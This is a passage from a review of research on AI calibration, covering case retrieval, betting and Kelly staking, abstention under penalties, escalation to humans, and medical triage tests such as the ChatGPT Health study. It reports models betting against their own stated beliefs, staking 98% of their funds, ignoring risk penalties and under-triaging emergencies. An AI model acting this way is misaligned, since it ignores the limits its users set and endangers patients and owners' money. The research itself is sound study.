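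When a source's three reports were copies, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of about 2.9 reports instead of one. Starting from even odds, that would raise confidence to 86% when only 65% was justified. When reports were partly dependent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol almost exactly matched the correct weights, while GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight. The strong models could therefore avoid double counting when the prompt described the dependence. A case store usually won't include that description, so even a strong model might not know that two records came from the same episode.

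Shao and colleagues found that telling the model to count each source once helped Haiku when the reports were copies, but hurt Haiku, Opus and Sol when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol had been close to the correct answer on the independent reports, but following the instruction made them discard real evidence, and their answers were then typically off by about 21 percentage points. Grouping the reports under their sources, without an instruction to discount them, barely changed the average error.

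Duplicates are common in retrieved material. *One Fact, Many Places* examined 48 questions about long documents in which the key fact appeared on more than one page. For about half of them, the top five search results included both the intended page and a copy. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), most of the models tested heavily discounted exact repeats. But the paper also warns that messages drawing on the same records or tools may contain much less independent information than their number suggests. Exact repeats are easy to recognise, but two nurses' notes about the same patient may look like notes about two patients.

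*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) proposes grouping records that share a source and limiting the total weight of each group, while keeping details found in only one record. For a case store, this would mean giving every hospital visit or trade an episode number. That seems better than keeping only one record per episode, since a patient's second visit may show that the first nurse was wrong.

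### A store that keeps only some cases

A store can also mislead an agent even when every record in it is accurate. Suppose a trading strategy wins half the time, and the program stores every winning trade but only one in five losing trades. Then 83% of the stored trades are winners. An agent that retrieves five at random from a large store has a 40% chance of seeing five winners, compared with 3% if the program stored every trade.

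If the store keeps only successful cases, the agent will retrieve five successes whether the strategy is good or bad. Those five cases are no evidence that the strategy works, even though they look like a perfect record.

The same thing can happen with risk in triage. Suppose that 2% of patients with a certain complaint are seriously ill, and a hospital stores all of their cases but only one in ten of the others, because serious cases are more instructive. Seriously ill patients then make up 17% of the stored cases with that complaint, and an agent that treats this share as the risk will overestimate it more than eightfold. Wong and Wong had a good reason to include extra patients from the rare categories in their store of 3,000 visits, since a purely random sample might have contained too few to retrieve. But the share of urgent cases in a store built this way differs from the share among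 patients who arrive for triage.

If the developers know the rule used to select the stored cases, they can correct for it. In the trading example, they would count each stored loss as five. They can't do this if the store kept no losses, and they may not know the rule if staff chose the cases informally. The correction also won't fix recorded outcomes that earlier treatment or trading costs have distorted.

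These calculations show how a biased store could affect an agent that doesn't correct for the bias. Yao and colleagues reversed the labels in a store but did not remove the failures, so their experiment doesn't show whether models can detect that failures are missing.

### Irrelevant and contradictory material

Retrieval programs usually return something even when the store contains nothing useful. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested how unhelpful passages affect the confidence that models state. They gave models factual questions with a passage that contained the answer, then added two unhelpful passages. Each added passage was unrelated to the question, was on topic but didn't answer it, or supported a wrong answer.

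The models became more confident on average when given passages that were irrelevant or merely on topic, although neither kind helped to answer the question. Passages that supported a wrong answer harmed calibration most, because the models were right less often but about as confident as before. The equivalent for an agent that uses past cases would be retrieving three similar patients with conflicting triage levels and remaining just as confident.

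Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, found a similar problem. When they rewrote supporting passages to be misleading, three open models often gave wrong answers with high token confidence, even on questions they usually got right without help. The researchers also trained a separate program to predict errors from a model's internal activity. It detected unreliable answers better than token uncertainty did, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

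Liu and colleagues tried two ways to improve the models' stated confidence. They first told the models to ignore irrelevant passages and to fall back on their own knowledge if the passages conflicted or none of them helped. Averaged over four models, this lowered the ECE from 0.41 to 0.35, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.64. The rules therefore reduced the overall calibration error without making it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. They then trained the models on about 2,000 of their own responses, chosen because the model had judged the passages correctly and stated a suitable confidence. After training, the ECE was 0.30 and the AUROC was 0.73. Three of the four models kept or improved their accuracy.

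The rule about conflicts suits factual questions better than past cases. If two passages give different birthplaces for the same person, at least one is wrong. But if one of two similar patients recovered and the other died, both records may be right. The conflict is evidence of how uncertain the outcome is, so an agent should lower its confidence instead of ignoring the cases.

### When one document is relevant

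Retrieval can greatly improve calibration when it finds the right document. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models of about seven billion parameters short factual questions, along with different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant documents. They measured confidence in several ways, including how often 16 attempts at a question gave the same answer. The table shows the Brier scores for that measure.

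| Documents in the prompt | English questions | Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| Ten irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| One relevant and nine irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.078 |

Much of the improvement from a relevant document probably comes from higher accuracy, since questions that a model almost always gets right produce low Brier scores. With a relevant document, the models were somewhat underconfident on most kinds of question. The harm from irrelevant documents depended on how the researchers measured confidence. With one prompt that asked the model to state a probability, the Brier score on English questions improved from 0.445 without documents to 0.139 with ten irrelevant ones.

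These scores leave out questions the models declined to answer, and irrelevant documents made them decline more often. Without documents, the Chinese-language model never declined a question it could answer. With ten irrelevant documents, it declined 36% of such questions. The documents therefore made the model overconfident in some answers and too cautious about others.

Training a model to say "I don't know" made this worse, raising the figure from 36% to 68%. Training it on examples that included irrelevant documents lowered the figure to 27%, but the resulting model did worse than the original when a relevant document was present. A two-stage method worked better. It first compares the model's uncertainty with and without the documents to decide whether the model should answer from its own knowledge. It considers declining only if neither source seems adequate. For the model trained with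 irrelevant documents, using this method instead of a single confidence threshold raised the share of correct answers and proper refusals from 67% to 73% and cut unnecessary refusals from 46% to 18%.

To adapt this method for triage, the agent could assess each patient with and without past cases. If the retrieved cases raised its confidence sharply, the nurse would know to inspect them.

### Search tools and code tools

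Agents also use tools other than retrieval. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared web search with a tool that runs code. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with no tool, with a tool explained in the prompt, and with a tool it had been trained to use. They then averaged the model's confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

| Questions and tool | Accuracy: no tool, prompted, trained | Confidence when wrong: no tool, prompted, trained |
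|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 16%, 34%, 43% | 88%, 90%, 95% |
| HotpotQA, search | 19%, 22%, 27% | 86%, 91%, 97% |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, code | 12%, 4%, 18% | 97%, 92%, 87% |
| MATH-500 mathematics, code | 63%, 49%, 77% | 97%, 91%, 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its mistakes, while code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code may stop with an error message, which warns the model of the mistake. A search usually returns pages whether or not they answer the question, and the model may become more confident simply because it has searched. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the search questions tested facts and the code questions tested mathematics.

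Search also helped the model answer more questions correctly, so its overall calibration didn't necessarily get worse even though it became more confident in its mistakes. On Natural Questions, the model without tools was 88% confident in its shared mistakes and answered only 16% of all questions correctly. If it was about as confident in its other answers, the overall gap between its confidence and accuracy was around 72 points. The trained search model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.53, which suggests a gap of about 53 points. On HotpotQA, the same comparison gives about 67 points without search and 70 with it. Search may have reduced average overconfidence on Natural Questions while making the remaining mistakes harder to spot.

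The researchers then tried a reward that depends on both the answer and the confidence q. A correct answer earns 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²] and a wrong answer loses β₂q², where β₁ and β₂ set the strength of the incentives. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the model earns the most on average by reporting its true chance of being right. Any correct answer also earns more than any wrong one. On Natural Questions, this reward lowered the small model's ECE from 0.53 to 0.30 and raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.70, with slightly better accuracy. A simpler reward based on the Brier score brought the ECE down to 0.09, but accuracy fell from 43% to 22%, so choosing between the two agents by ECE alone would mean choosing the one that is wrong far more often.

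*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* presents SuffiCE, a method for training a model's confidence to follow the evidence. It gives the model the same question with different amounts of evidence, measures how often the model answers correctly with each amount, and trains its token confidence to match. On clinical diagnosis and multi-step questions, SuffiCE lowered the Brier score by up to 60% and raised the AUROC by up to 0.16. The trained confidence depended on which evidence was present as well as how much. A case-based agent needs this sensitivity, although the clinical task used evidence about the patient being diagnosed, not records of other patients.

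### Worked examples in epilepsy

Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, tested the effect of worked examples in a medical task. Eight older models, including GPT-4, read 1,269 descriptions of seizures and estimated the likelihood that each seizure had started in each of seven brain regions. The researchers scored these estimates against an actual outcome, the region whose surgical removal had stopped the patient's seizures. They measured confidence by how strongly a model's estimates favoured some regions over others.

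Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised average confidence by 13.75%. When the examples included an epilepsy specialist's reasoning, the increase was 21%. Accuracy and Brier scores also improved, so the examples did more than raise confidence. With five plain examples, the median gain in F1, an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, was 6.49%.

It is unclear whether confidence rose by the right amount. GPT-4's F1 score rose only from 52.3% without examples to 53.4% with its best prompt. That improvement alone would not justify a large rise in its confidence, though earlier underconfidence could. The examples were representative cases that showed the models how to do the task, not the closest matches to each new patient, so the models had less opportunity to copy an answer from a near-identical case.

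### The case for retrieval in triage

The best evidence for retrieving past patients' cases comes from Wong and Wong, who compared their Hong Kong triage agent with the same model, DeepSeek-V3, without retrieval. Senior nurses who didn't know the original triage decisions had agreed on the correct category for each of the 236 test patients. The model chose the nurses' category for 54% of patients without retrieval and 80% with it.

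Most of the gain came from less over-triage. With the five categories combined into three bands, the share of patients the model rated more urgent than they were fell from 28.8% to 12.7%. Under-triage was already rare and fell from four patients to three. Past cases helped most in categories 3 and 4, where patients are hardest to tell apart, while guideline sections helped most with the critically ill. Overall, retrieving only past cases worked better than retrieving only guidelines, and retrieving both worked best. Accuracy improved as the store grew from 1,000 to 3,000 visits.

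The stored cases and the test patients came from the same hospital, so retrieval may have helped partly by teaching the model local habits, but the patients' outcomes suggest that it did more than that. Of the 96 patients whose condition later proved mild, the system with retrieval correctly gave a low priority to 77, compared with 66 for the model alone. Of the 130 whose condition proved more serious, it recognised 124, compared with 122 for the model alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

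The model without retrieval put every patient whom the nurses considered most urgent in the top band, but the system with retrieval missed three of these 46 patients (6.5%). That is too few to show that retrieval caused the misses. But a large gain in average accuracy can hide such mistakes, so a hospital should test for them on many more urgent patients before using such a system.

Wong and Wong measured triage decisions but not calibration, and they did not report how often the system's high-confidence recommendations were right. Retrieval could have made the system's confidence labels more reliable or made it more confident in its remaining mistakes, as search did for the model that Xuan and colleagues tested.

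### Where evidence is missing

The evidence that retrieved cases cause overconfidence in triage or trading is indirect. It combines studies of how factual documents affect confidence with studies of how past cases affect decisions. None of these studies measured how retrieving past patients changes an agent's stated confidence and then compared that confidence with the new patients' outcomes. None tested a trading agent with and without its past trades, and tests with fabricated market panels address a different question.

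The evidence is also limited by model size. The experiments on retrieval noise, refusal and search used models with about 3 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Yao and colleagues' label effect disappeared in the largest models while the facts effect remained, so we can't assume that larger models will keep all the weaknesses of small ones or lose them all.

A hospital could fill the main gap in the evidence with records it already has. It would run the same agent on the same patients with and without retrieved cases, record the agent's probability of a defined outcome each time, and compare the Brier scores and AUROC. This would show whether the cases improve the agent's forecasts or only raise its confidence.

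## When does misplaced confidence become a harmful action?

Misplaced confidence does harm when it changes what someone does. An agent that estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack at 60% when it is really 30% is badly overconfident, but the patient needs urgent tests either way. A much smaller error can be fatal if it leads to a patient being sent home without those tests.

### The probability at which acting is right

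Suppose a missed emergency does 99 times as much harm as a needless referral, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the chance of an emergency is p, sending the patient home costs 99p on average and referring the patient costs 1 − p. Referral is better when

99p > 1 − p, or p > 1/100.

The agent should therefore refer anyone with a risk above 1%. The ratio between the two harms is a matter of judgment, so the hospital has to choose it. The ratio may change when the department is full, because each needless referral then delays someone else.

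Suppose the agent estimates a 0.5% risk for a group of patients whose true risk is 3%, and so sends them home. The average loss is 0.03 × 99 = 2.97 per patient, about three times the 0.97 from referring them. If these patients are a tenth of all those the agent sees, the error of 2.5 percentage points adds only 0.0025 to its expected calibration error (ECE). Estimating 40% for the same share of patients when the true risk is 20% would add 0.02, eight times as much, but the agent would refer them at either figure.

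An evaluator who knows the threshold can avoid this problem by adding up the losses from the agent's decisions, but that still takes many cases. If 100 low-risk patients all stay well, that is barely enough to rule out a true risk of 3%. Ruling out 1% takes about 300 patients without an emergency.

### How overconfidence inflates a bet

In trading, much of the harm comes from the size of the bet. In 1956 John Kelly worked out what share of their money gamblers should stake for it to grow fastest over many bets. Staking everything on each favourable bet is a mistake because gains and losses multiply, so a 50% gain followed by a 50% loss turns 100 into 75.

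Suppose a trader stakes a share f of its capital on an even-money bet, which pays as much as it risks, and has a chance p of winning. A win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The average growth per bet, measured in logarithms so that repeated bets add up, is

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is highest when f = 2p − 1, so a trader that wins 52% of the time should stake 4% of its capital. The table shows what happens to agents that follow the same rule and win 52% of their bets, but believe they will win more often. Each agent starts with 100. "Typical capital" is the geometric mean over all possible sequences of wins and losses.

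| Believed chance of winning | Stake | Typical capital after 10 bets | Typical capital after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (correct) | 4% | 101 | 108 |
| 54% | 8% | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 20% | 88 | 29 |
| 70% | 40% | 50 | 0.09 |

The agent that believes it has a 70% chance of winning loses half its typical capital in ten bets, despite having a real edge. Its average capital still rises from 100 to 117, because a few lucky sequences earn a lot; ten straight wins would multiply the money by 29. A test that reported only the average return would make this agent look profitable.

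An agent that puts its chance of winning at 54% when the true chance is 52% stakes twice the correct amount, known as the Kelly stake. That is roughly the limit beyond which growth turns negative. *Betting Around the Clock* (2026) explains that the wealth of a bettor who stakes more than this limit will eventually fall below any given level. In one of its examples, the Kelly stake is 6% of wealth and the limit is about 12%, but the limit falls to about 8% in a model where the pace of the market varies at random.

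*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives the Kelly stake for other odds. If a winning bet pays r times the stake, it is [rp − (1 − p)]/r. The paper also shows that when the odds include no fee, a Kelly bettor's average growth equals the amount by which its log score beats the market's. In the example, the market's implied forecast of 50% has a log score of 0.693, and the most overconfident agent's forecast of 70% has a worse score of 0.763. That agent's average growth is therefore −0.070 per bet.

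Professional bettors often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount to allow for errors in their estimates. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) gives the best fraction as s²/(s² + τ²), where s measures the size of real edges and τ the size of the errors in estimating them. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half. Staking this fraction has the same effect as correcting the overconfident estimate and then staking the full Kelly amount. Halving the stake would correct it for the agent that believes 54%, but the agent that believes 70% would still stake 20%, five times the correct amount.

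### Selecting the worst forecasts to act on

Choosing which forecasts to act on can favour overestimates, as it probably did when ChatGPT listed the conjectures it expected to settle. *JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models forecast 324 Japanese horse races without seeing the odds. A program then bet on each model's top pick whenever the forecast and the odds together implied a profit. This rule favours races in which the model's forecast is high compared with the market's.

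When DeepSeek-V4-Flash forecast each race directly, it was underconfident overall, predicting a win rate of 17.9% across all races when the actual rate was 22.1%. But on the bets that the rule selected, it was overconfident, predicting 17.5% and winning only 7.2%. All nine models tested overestimated their chances on the selected bets, both when they forecast directly and when they wrote forecasting programs. A calibration score for all the forecasts would not have revealed this overconfidence, so evaluators should also score the forecasts that led to action separately.

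### Answering whatever the penalty

An agent can also have a usable probability and fail to act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on three sets of questions. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost a set number of points, up to 100, and abstaining scored zero. The prompt stated the penalty and asked for the model's confidence. Answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds 50% for a penalty of one, about 91% for ten and about 99% for 100, by the same arithmetic as in Kalai and colleagues' proposed grading rule.

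As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence and accuracy stayed about the same, as they should. But the models kept answering almost every question. To measure how much this lowered their scores, the researchers replaced each model's decisions with the ones its stated confidence called for. The table shows results for some of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, averaged over penalties of ten or more. Scores are divided by 1 + λ so that they can be compared across penalties.

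| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score if it had followed its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.853 | −0.169 |

GPT-5-nano lost almost all its points by answering when its confidence was too low to justify the risk. An agent that is 51% sure shouldn't risk a penalty of ten. Gemini-3-Flash would still have lost 0.169 if it had answered only when its confidence justified the risk, whereas never answering would have scored zero. That remaining loss comes from overconfidence, and a better decision rule can't remove it.

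The basic prompt told models to "provide your best answer", which may have discouraged them from abstaining, but a second prompt that told them to abstain if they weren't confident enough made little difference.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found much the same when they tested 11 models on school mathematics, graduate-level science and medical exam questions. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even with a penalty of 100 points for each wrong answer. With 1 point for each right answer, a model that is right 90% of the time would lose an average of 9.1 points per question. However, small models learned to abstain when the researchers included the penalty in their training.

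### When every option is wrong

In both of those experiments the model might have been right. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) removed that possibility by deleting the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. A model lost a point if it chose one of the remaining options and lost nothing if it abstained. The instructions were to abstain if no option was valid.

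GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 11.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 20.7% of the time. Ignorance doesn't explain most of these choices, because the rates were nearly as high (10.2% and 19.4%) on questions that each model had answered correctly in every earlier run with the right option present.

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from half a point to two points had almost no effect on the six models Kim and Jung tested this way. This is weaker evidence of indifference to risk than it may seem, because a correct answer earned four points, so a model that thought it had a 40% chance of being right should have answered under all three penalties. The wording of the instructions had a larger effect. When the prompt stated the penalty but didn't mention that every option might be wrong, Gemini-3.0-Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, compared with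 9.1% when the prompt did mention it.

### Bets that contradict stated beliefs

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in line with the beliefs they state. They asked seven models for the probability of future events on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Separately, they showed each model the market's probability and told it to bet up to $100 in line with its beliefs. Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated belief at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in a majority of cases.

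Most of the models could do the arithmetic. When the question was about a fair coin, GPT-4o and two Gemini models placed exactly the right bets. One possible explanation for the errors is that models confuse a likely event with a good bet. If an agent gives an event a 70% chance and the market price implies 90%, the agent should bet against the event even though it expects it to happen. Partly deferring to the market can't explain the errors, because an agent that moves its estimate part of the way from 70% towards 90% should still bet against the event.

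The models could also use a search tool for trivia questions. They were told that it was reliably correct and that they should use it only when unsure. Models generally searched more when they were less confident, but the link was moderate, and for some models close to zero. Across the experiments, better-calibrated models were barely more consistent (an average correlation of 0.17). That figure is uncertain because it comes from only seven models, mostly from 2024, but it is a good reason to test an agent's actions as well as its stated probabilities.

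Longer tasks give a model more chances to depart from its own plan. Grady and colleagues had five models bet on a full season of English football, five times each. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule in its reasoning, but in seven of the 25 runs, the model wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes and never used it when betting. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function, struggled with the format of the betting tool, and ended one run by accidentally staking 98% of its remaining money on a single match. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that its forecasting program had produced an implausible edge, but followed the program anyway.

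Recent wins and losses can also change how much an agent bets. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) tested six models in a betting game, and all six went bankrupt more often when they could stake between $5 and $100 than when every stake was $10. When they could choose, the share of their balance they staked rose by 58% after a loss and by 28% after a win. Someone following the Kelly rule would keep staking the same share if the odds didn't change. A trading agent that behaved like these models could bankrupt its owner after a week of losses, even if its forecasts were steady and well calibrated.

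### Handing the decision to a person

Many agents can pass a difficult case to a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) work out when they should. If the agent has a probability p of being right, and an error is R times as bad as using a person's time, the average loss from acting is R(1 − p) and the loss from passing the case on is 1. The agent should therefore act only when p is above 1 − 1/R, which is 75% if an error is four times as bad as passing the case on and 99% if it is 100 times as bad. This assumes that the person always decides correctly, but a triage nurse at the end of a night shift may not.

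Researchers tested eight models on four kinds of decision, including loan approvals and hotel cancellations. The prompt gave each model the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for the case. The model then made a prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a person. The researchers used these choices to estimate the accuracy at which each model would act half the time, which was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error cost about twice as much as escalating, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost about eleven times as much, although the prompt hadn't mentioned costs. A company that swapped one model for the other could greatly change how many cases reached its staff without realising it.

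The researchers then removed the accuracy figure from the prompt and used how often each model escalated to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. That estimate was higher than the model's actual accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate was 80% overall, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it ranged from 38 points too low on one group of loans to 27 points too high on one group of online comments. The method assumes that a model uses its own estimate as it would use an accuracy figure in the prompt, so it measures confidence less directly than asking the model to state it.

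Telling the models that an error was four times as bad as escalating helped most when they could also reason at length. The table shows how often they made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

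This is more encouraging than the abstention results, as is Smolin and Wilder's finding that GPT-5.6 Terra stayed close to the thresholds it was given. But the task was easier because the prompt supplied the probability. A triage agent has to estimate the risk before it can weigh the consequences.

### Choosing tasks after success and failure

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models become more careful after they fail. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. Before each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it did the work and learned the result. The researchers ran 512 sequences, choosing tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore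 earn nothing on average, while perfect judgment would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

Every model remained overconfident after nine contracts, but some became much more selective. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those it was offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting at nearly the same rate and roughly broke even. Sonnet earned more because it stopped accepting tasks it had been only moderately confident about. Its AUROC didn't improve, so it hadn't become better at telling which tasks it could do.

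Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their inflated estimates. Each model tended to accept contracts above some level of stated confidence and decline those below it. Wang and colleagues found that models ignored their confidence, but both findings could hold because the tests differed. Barkan and colleagues never changed the stakes, and they inferred each model's threshold from its own choices. A model that always used the same threshold could therefore pass their test but fail Wang and colleagues' test, in which the penalty rose to 100. The prompt format may matter too, because the contract prompt asked for the probability and the decision on the same line and warned the model about overconfidence.

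The practical remedy in either case is to have ordinary code compare the agent's stated probability with a threshold set by the hospital or fund. This fixes the agent's failure to act on its stated confidence, but it makes the accuracy of that probability matter even more. If the agent states 0.5% when it should state 3%, and the threshold lies between the two, the code will send the patient home every time.

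### What people do with a confident recommendation

When a person makes the final decision, the agent's confidence does harm only if the person relies on it too much. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual participants saw only the start of an AI's answer to a hard geography question, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to trust the answer or look it up. They relied heavily on confident wording in every language tested, and trusted plain answers with no sign of confidence even more than emphatic ones. An agent that prints only "level 3" may therefore seem surer than one that adds "definitely".

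Confident wording was a poor guide to accuracy. When prompted to express its certainty, GPT-4o got about 15% of its most strongly worded answers wrong, and the smallest model got 49% wrong. Hedging didn't always protect people either. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra hedging.

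Confidence labels can work better than wording if they separate good advice from bad. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles alone, then revise their answers after seeing advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right half the time and was labelled high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when right advice was labelled high or wrong advice was labelled low, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed.

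Misleading confidence labels did harm whether they were too high or too low. People were more likely to abandon a correct answer when wrong advice was labeled with high confidence, and they often rejected correct advice labeled with low confidence. In triage, a nurse could dismiss an underconfident agent's correct warning about a sick patient.

The experiment compared labels that were perfectly informative with labels that were exactly backwards, and most real agents' labels fall between the two. Many agents give high confidence to nearly everything, as Kaddour and colleagues' programming agents did. A label that hardly varies can't help a nurse decide which recommendations to check. Showing uncertainty is therefore most useful when the agent's confidence discriminates well between right and wrong recommendations for the kind of patient the nurse is treating. A hospital can measure this before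 showing nurses the label.

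## What do tests of medical triage show?

Most tests of AI triage count how often a model picks the wrong level of urgency. This error rate alone doesn't show overconfidence, because a model that makes many errors isn't overconfident if its stated confidence is also low. A few studies also record the model's confidence rating or probability, and fewer still compare the probabilities with what later happened to the patients.

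### The ChatGPT Health study

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice directly to the public. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system and medical school, tested it within days. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. The researchers ran each of these 60 written cases under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had commented on how serious the symptoms were, and whether a problem such as poor insurance stood in the way of care.

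For each of the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the correct answers from clinical guidelines, and for half the vignettes they accepted only one level. On those, ChatGPT Health chose correctly in 93% of responses when the patient needed a doctor within weeks and 77% when the patient needed one within 24 to 48 hours, but in only 35% when the patient could stay at home and 48% in emergencies. In the other 33 of the 64 emergency responses (52%), it under-triaged the patient by advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours.

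That figure rests on only four vignettes about two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma vignettes account for 28 of the 33 errors. Responses to the 16 variations of a vignette also tend to be right or wrong together. If their correlation is 0.5, Kish's design effect is 8.5, so the 64 responses carry about as much information as eight independent ones. In an extra test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the system made no under-triage errors in 128 responses.

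Some of ChatGPT Health's explanations seem overconfident. In one asthma case, it identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of respiratory failure, then discounted it partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In borderline vignettes, the share of answers that moved to another triage level rose from 3% to 13% when the vignette included a lay comment, such as a friend's reassurance.

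The prompt also included a request for a confidence score, but the article reports no analysis of those scores. The study therefore shows that the system made errors, but not how confident it was when it made them.

### How much depends on the answer format?

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Medical Economics that it had designed the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that performance would be unlikely to improve with real users, because they would describe their symptoms less completely than the vignettes did. This is plausible for a single message, but less so when the system can ask for missing details. The team plans to test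 updated versions, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of the format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave one version of each of the 60 vignettes to six general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they could not test it. They used either the original wording or a rewrite in a patient's voice, and asked for either a one-letter answer or an ordinary written reply. Two models then assigned each written reply to one of the four levels.

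| Format | Answers within the accepted range | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, written reply | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice, written reply | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's voice, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points, but under-triage of emergencies tripled between the lowest and highest rows. Every patient-voice reply that the graders counted as under-triage fell one level short. These replies typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a home test showed high blood sugar. The scale has no level for "today", so the graders recorded "within 24 to 48 hours".

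About 60% of the patient-voice replies made the urgency depend on something the model didn't know. This can be a sensible way to express uncertainty, as long as the patient can check the unknown fact, but requiring the model to answer with a single letter hides it.

Letter answers can also make models look less safe. In the same paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues report an earlier experiment with a different asthma case. Three models recommended emergency care in all 25 written replies but in no more than six of 25 letter answers. The researchers have since withdrawn their broader claim that natural conversation rescues triage performance. They also note that models generate a new answer for each format, so the differences combine changes in the advice with changes in how graders interpret it.

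Format doesn't explain every failure. When the asthma vignette listed only symptoms, models under-triaged it in most responses, whatever the format. But a physician who reviewed some of the answers disagreed that this patient needed the emergency department, so this result may partly reflect a difference of opinion between doctors.

Newer models still miss urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 50 and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. These error rates don't measure how confident the models were.

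### AcuityBench

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of lettered answers and conversational replies. It combines five public collections, including forum posts, patient messages and the ChatGPT Health vignettes, into 914 cases with the same four levels. Twenty emergency physicians rated about three-quarters of the cases, with five physicians per case, and the rest kept their original labels. Twelve models answered every case both by choosing a level and by replying as they would to a patient. Another model judged how urgent each reply sounded.

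On the 527 cases with one agreed level, every model over-triaged less and under-triaged more in conversation. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Correct: choice, conversation | Over-triage: choice, conversation | Under-triage: choice, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3%, 71.9% | 7.7%, 2.5% | 7.1%, 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2%, 77.2% | 14.2%, 4.9% | 8.5%, 17.8% |
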